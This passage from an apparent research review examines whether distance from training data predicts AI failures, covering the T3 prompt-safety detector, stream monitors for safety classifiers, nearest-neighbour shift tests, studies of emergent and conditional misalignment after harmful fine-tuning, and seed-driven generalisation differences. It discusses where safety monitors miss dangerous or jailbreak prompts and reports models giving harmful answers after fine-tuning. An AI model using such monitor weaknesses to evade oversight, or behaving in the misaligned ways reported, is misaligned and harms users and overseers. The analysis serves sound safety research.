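The pretrained model did much worse when the familiar and shifted texts came from the same news collection and differed only in topic. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.550 and missed 93.9% of the new topics. Nearest neighbors had an AUROC of 0.816 and missed 84.5%. Here fine-tuning helped, raising the AUROC for nearest neighbors to 0.925. So the near-perfect results may mainly show that a pretrained model can recognize which dataset a text came from.

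### Learning what safe prompts look like

*Trust The Typical* applies this kind of detection to AI safety with a method called T3. T3 flags anything unlike the safe prompts it was trained on, so it needs no harmful examples for training. It works in four steps.

1. Three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) embed about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations.
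2. Each encoder also embeds the new prompts, and T3 computes four statistics that compare each new prompt's neighbors with those of the safe prompts.
3. T3 fits a model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts. One version fits a mixture of bell curves, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around familiar data.
4. It flags any new prompt whose 12 numbers are unusual.

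For the statistics, the neighborhood of a prompt is a ball that reaches as far as its k-th nearest neighbor in its own set. For a safe prompt that set is the safe prompts, and for a new prompt it is the current batch of new prompts. With m safe prompts, the statistics are:

- **Precision:** 1 if the new prompt lies in the neighborhood of any safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density:** the number of safe prompts whose neighborhoods contain the new prompt, divided by km.
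- **Recall:** the share of safe prompts that lie in the new prompt's own neighborhood.
- **Coverage:** 1 if at least one safe prompt lies in the new prompt's neighborhood, and 0 otherwise.

In a made-up example, the embeddings lie on a line, the safe prompts are at 0, 1, 2 and 4, and k is 1. One batch of new prompts is at 0.5, 1.4 and 9, and another is at 1.4, 9 and 9.5.

| Statistic | Ordinary prompt at 1.4, first batch | Strange prompt at 9, first batch | Strange prompt at 9, second batch |
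|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Recall and coverage detect the strange prompt only when another strange prompt is close to it. In the first batch, the strange prompt's nearest neighbor is an ordinary prompt, so its neighborhood is large enough to contain two safe prompts. Both statistics are therefore the same as for the ordinary prompt.

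T3's results depend heavily on recall and coverage. In the paper's comparison on four benchmarks, FPR@95 was 0.1% to 1.6% with all four statistics but 21% to 35% without these two. A benchmark can supply thousands of harmful prompts from one source, and these may well be one another's neighbors. A single dangerous prompt in ordinary traffic would have ordinary prompts as neighbors, so T3 could do much worse there.

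The paper tests T3 on 18 benchmarks of toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), harms in many languages and excessive refusals. The table gives results for the one-class SVM version of T3, alongside the lowest FPR@95 that any other method achieved in the same tables of the paper.

| Benchmark | T3's AUROC | T3's FPR@95 | Lowest other FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
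| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| OR-Bench (safe prompts that seem harmful) | 0.934 | 25.2% | 14.8% |

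The paper's headline comparison is with DuoGuard, a safety classifier described as "the best baseline", which has rates of 75.2% and 61.7% against T3's 2.0% and 3.5%. But the commercial Perspective API does better than DuoGuard in the paper's own table, with 51.7% and 10.7%. T3 still has the lowest rate on both benchmarks. The Perspective API's rate is about 26 times as high on the first and 3 times as high on the second.

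The paper defines FPR@95 as the false-alarm rate, but its figures fit the other convention, which counts misses. In a test with 46 jailbreak prompts and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 jailbreak prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. On OR-Bench, the rate of 25.17% matches 151 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. If this reading is right, T3 missed 2.0% of the harmful texts on OffensEval, and its false-alarm rate is 5%, because the threshold accepts 95% of safe prompts.

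### What the benchmarks compare

In most of these tests, the harmful texts come from the benchmark and the safe ones from T3's collection of instructions and conversations. OffensEval consists of social media posts, so a detector could do well by telling posts from instructions, whether or not the posts are offensive. Arora and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on both datasets in each of their 12 background shifts, and its AUROC was always at least 0.967, so superficial differences between datasets can be enough to tell them apart.

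A fair test would include harmless texts of the same kind as the harmful ones. T3 detected violations of human resources policies with an AUROC of 0.998, but the safe half of that test contained general prompts rather than ordinary questions about human resources. Its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 for toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, and the paper presents this as evidence that harm has the same geometric signature in every language. But the paper describes the safe reference data as English, so a harmless prompt in Japanese might also be far from those data, and the test apparently included no such prompts.

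The paper also evaluated T3 on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labeled for harm. It again took the safe half of the test data from its own collection, and it counted every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, even those labeled harmless.

When topic and style match more closely, the results are mixed. One test used pairs of replies from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which people had chosen one reply and rejected the other. The embeddings in a pair often had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and no method did significantly better than chance. The paper attributes this to the data, since many of the supposedly safe replies contain profanity, but its appendix lists the same dataset among the sources of safe prompts for the main experiments. OR-Bench is better evidence for T3. The safe and harmful prompts both come from that benchmark, and T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934 after learning from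 3,500 of the safe ones. Llama Guard, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text, still missed fewer harmful prompts than T3 did.

T3 compares prompts with safe use, which is reasonable for blocking toxic requests. It would not flag the requests that the imagined scheduling assistant mishandles, because they are harmless and typical.

### Watching a stream of prompts

A monitor can also collect several prompts and test them together. Leong (2026) tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using the outputs of four classifiers that each give every prompt a probability of being unsafe. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 of these scores with an earlier reference sample.

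Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shift were paraphrases of harmful prompts, text that mixed languages, long conversations with harmful passages, public jailbreak prompts, and harmful prompts with suffixes optimized to fool a classifier. Repeating every combination of classifier, shift and window size 20 times gave 800 runs.

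The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts depending on the classifier and the shift, and no classifier was fastest on every shift. The monitor never missed a shift, and all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the switch or on the unshifted stream.

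The false-alarm rates were between 2.0% and 9.5% per stream of 500 harmless prompts. At those rates, a million harmless prompts would produce very roughly 40 to 190 false alarms. That number is manageable, but each alarm applies to a whole window of prompts.

The setting also made detection easier, because the shifted texts were mostly harmful and the reference texts harmless, so a working safety classifier should score them differently. Leong says the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. The software cut each long conversation to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor detected this shift too, and needed only about 25 prompts with one of the classifiers.

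All the traffic switched at once in these runs. In a simulation where only some of the prompts shifted, the KS monitor needed at least 20% of prompts to shift to detect the change 80% of the time, and it took about 365 prompts. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% to shift but took about 930 prompts.

Harmless variety in the traffic also caused false alarms. Leong set one classifier's threshold on uniform traffic and then tested it on a mixture of general prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM had a false-alarm rate of 100% in one run on the mixture and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two. An operator can recalibrate for existing variety, but new kinds of harmless traffic would presumably raise the rate again.

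Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers after an alarm. The system outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. To maintain that rate, it gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. Each weight is an estimated density ratio, which measures how much more common such examples have become. The system estimates these ratios by training a linear classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones, much as one would for the proxy A-distance.

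For three of the four safety classifiers, the old and new embeddings were perfectly separable. Every calibration example therefore seemed to have almost no chance of occurring in the new traffic, so all the weights fell to the minimum the system allowed. Because the weights were all equal, the adaptation had essentially no effect, and it gave no error message.

A linear classifier can separate two sets of high-dimensional embeddings even without a shift. A linear rule in 768 dimensions can generally split up to 769 points into any two groups. Leong randomly divided 500 embeddings of harmless prompts into two groups, and a linear classifier told them apart with 94% accuracy on its training data. Its AUROC on held-out data was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A monitor that used the classifier's training accuracy to measure distance would have reported a large shift when there was none.

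When the new traffic consisted of jailbreak prompts, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of label sets that contained the right answer from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, another safety classifier. However, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so these figures reflect a change in label as well as a change in the type of prompt.

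### A nearest-neighbor test for batches

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, offer a two-sample test designed for embeddings. It pools the reference texts with the new ones, finds the k nearest neighbors of each reference text, and counts how many of these are also reference texts. With n₁ reference texts among n in total, the expected count without a shift is

k n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1).

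With 250 texts of each kind and k = 1, the count is about 125 if there is no shift and 250 if the two groups are completely separate. The test reports a shift when the count is unusually high.

An older test by Henze also counts the new texts whose neighbors are new, which can hide a shift in high dimensions. Suppose the new texts have the same average embedding as the reference texts but vary more. Since distances concentrate, nearly every text of either kind has a reference text as its nearest neighbor. The reference count rises to about 250 and the count for new texts falls to about 0. The total stays near 250, almost exactly its expected value without a shift, so Henze's test detects nothing. In simulations with up to 2,500 dimensions, ASK-NN was the strongest of the five tests on this kind of shift, while Henze's lost almost all its power. MMD and a classical test of averages did better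 when the mean moved instead.

By the same reasoning, if the new texts vary less than the reference texts, the nearest neighbor of nearly every text is a new one. The count then falls toward 0, and a test that flags only high counts misses the shift. Zakharov and colleagues simulated only increases in variation, but deployment could easily be less varied than training, for example if a company uses a general model for one narrow task.

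On real text, ASK-NN distinguished human-written abstracts from GPT-4-written ones, with few misses at moderate sample sizes. A threshold set by repeatedly shuffling the labels kept false alarms at the intended 5%, but the theoretical threshold did not. The researchers also used the test to look for hallucinations, by comparing a model's internal states on a prompt with its states on its own answer. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 across three datasets and two models, which was competitive with the other tests but too weak to rely on.

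### A million prompts

Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 19,998 | 20,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 979,902 | 979,907 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 212 flagged prompts is dangerous, and reviewing every flagged prompt at a minute each would take about 335 hours. If T3's false-alarm rate is 5%, as its figures suggest, it would wrongly flag about 50,000 prompts.

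For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless prompts. Benchmarks are usually too small to establish a rate that low. A detector with that rate would raise only one or two false alarms on the 15,000 safe prompts used in T3's jailbreak tests.

A second check can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 90 dangerous prompts and 400 harmless ones would pass both. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both checks respond to unusual wording, so the second should use different evidence. *Trust The Typical* suggests a fast check for typicality followed by a method that reasons about the user's intent.

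A batch test doesn't avoid the problem. In this example 0.01% of the prompts are dangerous, whereas even CUSUM needed 4% in Leong's simulation.

For goal misgeneralization, the detector needs to catch distinguishing inputs. The 95% detection rate depends on these inputs looking unusual. If they look no more unusual than other prompts, the detector would flag only about two of the 100.

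## Whether measured distance predicts loss of performance

Detecting that prompts have shifted is easier than predicting how much the model's performance will drop. To test whether a distance predicts the drop, researchers compute the distance from unlabeled data and then use labels to measure how much performance fell. Distances often predict the drop better than guessing, but the relation between the two can change completely from one kind of shift to another.

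### Predicting the accuracy of image classifiers

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tried to predict how accurate 12 ImageNet classifiers would be on new image collections. They measured the distance between datasets in several ways, including MMD, the proxy A-distance and the Fréchet distance, which fits a bell curve to the features of each dataset and compares the two curves' means and covariances. For each distance, they fitted a straight line relating it to the accuracy lost on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, such as blurred ones. They then used the line to predict losses on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches.

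Predicting no change in accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using the proxy A-distance was not significantly better. Using MMD reduced the error to about 10 points, but a method that uses no distance did slightly better, with an error of 9.2 points. It estimates the classifier's accuracy as its average confidence on the new images (its average MSP).

The best method, with an error of 5.0 points, was the difference of confidences:

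DoC = (average confidence on familiar images) − (average confidence on new images).

Suppose a classifier is 76% accurate on familiar images with an average confidence of 82%, and its average confidence on new images is 70%. Average confidence alone predicts an accuracy of 70%. The difference of confidences is 12 points, and subtracting it from 76% gives a prediction of 64%, which corrects for the classifier's usual overconfidence. (This simple version was wrong by 7.2 points. The best version also fits a line.)

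On further artificial corruptions, Fréchet distance was wrong by just 3.9 points, the same as the difference of confidences, but it failed when the kind of shift changed. It would have seemed excellent if Guillory and colleagues had tested it only on corruptions. The difference of confidences also did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Its error there was 39 points, or 29 if the line was fitted to natural shifts.

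In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues' agent was about as confident after the coin was moved as before, so the difference of confidences would also have predicted almost no loss of performance there.

### Comparing divergences on language tasks

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, used a similar method on text. They trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative in 23 domains, such as different types of product, which gave 506 pairs of training and new domains. They also trained models to label parts of speech in eight domains, which gave another 56 pairs. To predict the loss of performance in a new domain, they fitted a line to the losses in other, labeled domains. The table gives the average error of these predictions in percentage points.

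| Method | Reviews | Parts of speech | Reviews with added tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average loss | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance on the text | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| Proxy A-distance on the model's features | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| Drop in confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |

On ordinary reviews, the proxy A-distance halved the prediction error, and labels from only three other domains were enough for usable predictions. On part-of-speech tagging, where performance losses varied little, it did worse than predicting the average loss every time.

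For the last column, Elsahar and Gallé tested an irrelevant shift by putting one tag at the start of every review from the training domain and a different tag on every review from the new one. The tags did not affect the right answer, but they made the two domains perfectly separable. The proxy A-distance on the text therefore took its maximum value for every pair, so the best prediction it could give was the average loss. New scenery in CoinRun has the same effect. The distance on the model's features also failed, though less badly in deeper models, whose later layers seem to have learned to ignore the tag.

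In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 measures of distance across 130 pairs of domains. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on one domain, tested it on another, and correlated each measure with the drop in performance. The table shows six of the measures. For Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, they used only word frequencies.

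| Measure | Parts of speech | Names of people and places | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

No measure was best on every task, and simple word counts did about as well as measures that used the language model's features. A linear correlation of 0.5, around the best for the first two tasks, leaves three quarters of the variation in losses unexplained. The choice of kernel mattered a lot for MMD. Of the four kernels tested, the Gaussian one gave the highest correlation for parts of speech and the lowest for names, and someone who didn't already know the losses would have no way to choose between the four. Kashyap and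 colleagues also found that the datasets were not distinct domains, because many texts were closer to another dataset than to their own.

Later results were weaker. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) covers seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between Jensen–Shannon divergence and the drop in performance was 0.43 and 0.53 on two tasks, and between −0.02 and 0.09 on the other five. The difference in difficulty between the two domains, measured by training and testing a separate model within each, correlated with the drop at 0.51 to 0.98. Part of that correlation is expected, since a model's score falls on a harder domain even if the shift itself does no harm. Any study that compares scores before and after a shift therefore risks mistaking the effect of difficulty for the effect of distance.

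### A test on real user prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, avoid that problem by comparing two models on the same prompts. Their data come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept 479,000 unique English opening prompts with the model's first reply, and split them in three ways to create 192 settings:

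- **Time (64 settings):** they divided the prompts into 12 equal periods, which they call months, trained on everything up to one month and tested on a later one.
- **User groups (56 settings):** they formed eight groups according to when people first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Regions (72 settings):** they used nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

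In each setting, one model learned from the months before the test month, or from a different group or region. A matched model, called the oracle, learned from data that included the test month, or that came from the test group or region. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each of 100 test prompts that neither had trained on. Fine-tuning three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models, and there were 57,600 comparisons in all.

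They measured the distance between 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts in four ways. The first, MAUVE, was originally a measure of how closely machine-written text resembles human text. It embeds all the prompts, groups the embeddings into clusters, and records how often each collection falls in each cluster. Call the two sets of frequencies P and Q. For each mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE plots the point

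(exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R))),

and the score is the area under the resulting curve. KL(P‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/R) over draws from P, and c is a scaling constant. Identical frequencies give a score of 1. If the two collections share no clusters, KL(P‖R) is −ln λ and KL(Q‖R) is −ln(1 − λ), and with the usual c = 5 the area is about 0.004. A lower MAUVE therefore means more shift. The measure's documentation, *MAUVE*, recommends it for relative comparisons, because the absolute score varies with the settings.

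The Δ-score is the chance that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is. A prompt is more typical if its embedding is more similar to those of the training prompts. A score of 0.5 means no shift by this measure, and lower scores mean more shift. If there are no ties, 1 − Δ is the AUROC of a detector that flags atypical prompts.

They calculated perplexity on the test prompts with the fine-tuned model. The published values are around 0.01, but perplexity can't be below 1, so they must have been rescaled. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many sequences of one to four words the two collections have in common.

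### Small distances and large losses

The table gives the averages for each kind of shift, along with the distances between random samples of WildChat.

| | Over time | Between user groups | Between regions | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (lower means more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower means more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity (higher means more shift) | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0186 | 0.0086 |
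| BLEU (lower means more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Lost to the matched model | 44% | 87% | 88% | – |
| Beat the matched model | 37% | 2% | 1% | – |
| Tied | 16% | 9% | 9% | – |

The shift between user groups was the smallest of the three on all four measures, yet models lost about twice as often under it as under the shift over time. Prompts from a different user group even had lower perplexity than a random sample. The shift between regions was far larger than the one between user groups, but the loss rate was almost the same.

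The same distance can also go with very different drops in performance. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE of 0.54 and lost 77% of comparisons. For shifts over time, the average MAUVE was also 0.54, but the loss rate was 44%. An operator who used past months with the same MAUVE to predict the loss rate in a new region would have badly underestimated it.

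The Δ-scores also show that a detector could learn little from single prompts. They correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 over time, 0.53 between user groups and 0.63 between regions.

Two equally good models would each win about as often as they lose, so a loss rate of 44% is close to what one would expect with no drop in performance. Leaving out ties, the models lost 54% of comparisons over time, 98% between user groups and 99% between regions. Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss of 73%, which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in quality.

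Much of the contrast between the time split and the other two may come from the design. In the time split, the matched model trained on every month up to and including the test month. If the test month was the eighth, only about an eighth of the matched model's training data came from that month, and the other model had trained on many of the same earlier months. In the splits by user group and region, all of the matched model's training data came from the test group or region, and none of the other model's did. Training the matched model only on the test month would be a fairer comparison and could well raise the loss rate for the time split.

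The matched models may have had other advantages too. Heavy users often sent the same template with different contents, so a matched model could have trained on near copies of its test prompts. WildChat's replies come from several OpenAI models, and groups may differ in which ones they used. A distance between prompts doesn't measure that difference. Some of the shift between regions may be a change of language, since one example prompt from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to include only English.

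Training sets had 10,000 examples for time and user groups but 5,000 for regions. Both models in a comparison had the same number, so the difference mainly affects comparisons between the three kinds of shift. The judge is a bigger concern, because GPT-4o may not have followed its instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers. Losing 98% of decided comparisons is a surprisingly bad result for a model that differs from its opponent only in which 10,000 conversations it was fine-tuned on. The study has no control in which two models train on different random samples of the same prompts. Such a control would show how much of the loss comes from the shift.

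Within the time splits, as the gap between the training data and the test month grows, MAUVE falls (meaning that distance increases) and the loss rate tends to rise. Seegmiller and Preum show this with averages for each length of gap and give no correlation coefficient. A longer gap also means that the two models share less training data, which could raise the loss rate by itself. Seegmiller and Preum report a similar pattern within the other two splits, as in the case of Tokyo and California. Distance may therefore be useful for tracking one kind of shift in one system, especially if someone occasionally checks it against real losses.

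### Distance and misaligned behavior

All these studies measure accuracy or the quality of answers, so they can't separate lost skills from a wrong goal.

Research on emergent misalignment addresses this question more directly. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers. For 822 prompts from a public chatbot site, they measured the cosine distance between the original model's activations on each prompt and its average activations on the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

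Models fine-tuned on harmful data gave less harmful answers to prompts farther from that data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A detector that used the fine-tuning data as its reference would therefore flag the wrong prompts, because it would rate the most dangerous ones as the most familiar.

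The correlation for single prompts is weaker than it seems. Li, Dai and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and they appear to have computed the correlation from those averages. If the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of only about 0.23 across single prompts would be enough to produce 0.73 across groups of 20. They also report the result from the best layer for each model, although many other layers gave similar results. In three of the four datasets, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer also tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the effect.

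Distance barely predicted changes in harmfulness when a question's wording changed but its meaning did not. Appending a few random tokens to a question changed the harmfulness of the answers greatly, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points depending on the model. The correlations between distance and these changes were only −0.12 to −0.06, and distance did little better on paraphrases. A direction in activation space fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it requires scored answers from the misaligned model, so someone must already have observed the bad behavior.

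*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on data that included poisonous recipes. The models gave more misaligned answers to questions in a maritime setting, which matched the context of the harmful examples, than to ordinary questions, whatever share of the data was harmful.

Models can also give misaligned answers to questions that are close to harmless training data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping and sharing data, such as telling researchers to retain their data so that others can reproduce their results. The models then gave similar advice about people's private data. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%, while scores on general safety tests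 did not change considerably.

This is close to goal misgeneralization. "Recommend keeping the data" and "recommend keeping the data where that is appropriate" fit the training examples equally well, but the two rules give different answers on the privacy questions. In the original models' activations, the privacy questions were almost as similar to the training questions as the training questions were to one another. Reducing this similarity during fine-tuning lowered the misalignment in most cases, which suggests that the similarity helped cause the failure. Adding just 50 good answers to privacy questions to the training data brought the misalignment rate back to its original level. The researchers wrote the privacy questions to resemble the training questions, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

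Even these studies score how harmful an answer is, without establishing what goal the model pursued. Researchers could measure that by adapting the shuffled math test by Mishra and colleagues, giving the models questions at increasing distances from the training questions and recording whether each wrong answer was option A or another option. A rise in option A answers would point to the proxy goal, while a rise in errors spread across the other options would point to lost skill. None of the studies that measured a distance made this distinction.

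## Behavior that changes with little or no shift in the inputs

Distance from training can predict a change in behavior only if the two change together, and often they don't. Models with the same training data can respond differently to the same unfamiliar inputs. A model can do something in deployment that it never did in testing, simply because people use it more. A one-letter label can also switch a model from answering questions to refusing them. (In concept shift, the right answers change and only λ registers it. Here the right answers stay the same.)

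Shift detectors can't help when the inputs haven't shifted at all. If the shift is a small cue, a general-purpose detector will probably miss it, but a check for that particular cue can find it every time.

### The same data can teach different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples, both set by a random seed. On new sentence pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average.

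The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails. On pairs that simply swap two nouns, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

As in the shuffled math test, a distance computed from the inputs alone is the same for every model, so it can't explain why one got every swap wrong and another got two thirds of them right. Perplexity detects pairs of this kind almost perfectly, as Arora and colleagues found, but that alarm would sound equally for all 100 models. (Distances on each model's own features could differ between seeds.)

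*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of models that had learned different rules. One used syntax and did relatively well, while the other used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order. Even the better group had learned the intended rule only partly, since guessing would score 50%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out training data. These models may behave very differently on other data. The paper contrasts this with structural failures, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged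 cancerous. Every copy of a model should share a structural defect, but a defect caused by underspecification can vary with the random seed.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only that rate can be estimated from the early data. The rate is 0.2 a day whether β is 0.3 and D is 10 or β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and 4.5% in the second.

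D'Amour and colleagues also analyze a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. They show that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one trained network, can roughly triple its error while barely changing the error of others that did equally well in training. The inputs move the same distance for every network, so that distance can't show which one will fail.

Trained networks also varied more on unfamiliar inputs. Across 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The researchers also trained 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured how closely each model's association of occupations with women or men followed US employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models all scored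 between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary task.

### A recent test with 278 seeds

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The models differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test problems mixed the two groups.

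The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only two of the 15 models that generalized best were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind, which had a median of 0.89, also did not predict generalization well.

The difference was in how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representation, their accuracy on mixed problems rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. Copying a better representation also helped Pythia-160M, a real language model, raising its accuracy on an unfamiliar task from 0.256 to 0.403.

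Limiting how fast the internal representation could change during fine-tuning raised the correlation between accuracy on familiar problems and accuracy on the mixed problems from 0.51 to 0.67. With this limit, accuracy on familiar problems ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. This check requires no deployment data, but it measures skill rather than goals, and the evidence for it so far comes from one artificial task.

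Researchers disagree about how much seeds matter in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions become more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' predictions never do. But its measure averages over tokens, so it could miss differences that appear on only a few inputs. For example, Yang and Park's poor models already agreed with the good one on 81% of next-token predictions before any copying.

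Seeds can affect safety as well as accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several runs that fine-tuned a Llama model of about a billion parameters on the same data. The model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

An ensemble can reveal that training data is ambiguous only if its members learn different rules. Changing the seed is sometimes enough to make them do so, as it was for the models McCoy and colleagues trained.

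### Rare behavior in an unchanged distribution

Suppose a model misbehaves on one query in a million, and test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the distance between testing and deployment is zero. The chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once in 10,000 test queries is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. A developer would need about three million test queries to raise that chance to 95%. In 100 million deployed queries, the developer would expect about 100 cases.

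The same arithmetic applies to training. If one CoinRun level in a million had a moved coin, in both training and deployment, a training sample of 100,000 levels would have about a 90% chance of containing none. The agent could then learn to run to the wall without losing reward.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such behavior from tests in which it never appears. The method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the behavior. A query that produced a refusal in testing might still have a 0.1% chance of producing dangerous instructions.

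1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query. For a specific answer, one can calculate p from the model's token probabilities. For a general kind of answer, one has to sample many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
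4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the top one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. If the scores follow the line, −ln p for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the factor is one half.

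| Rank of query | Elicitation probability | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Forecast |

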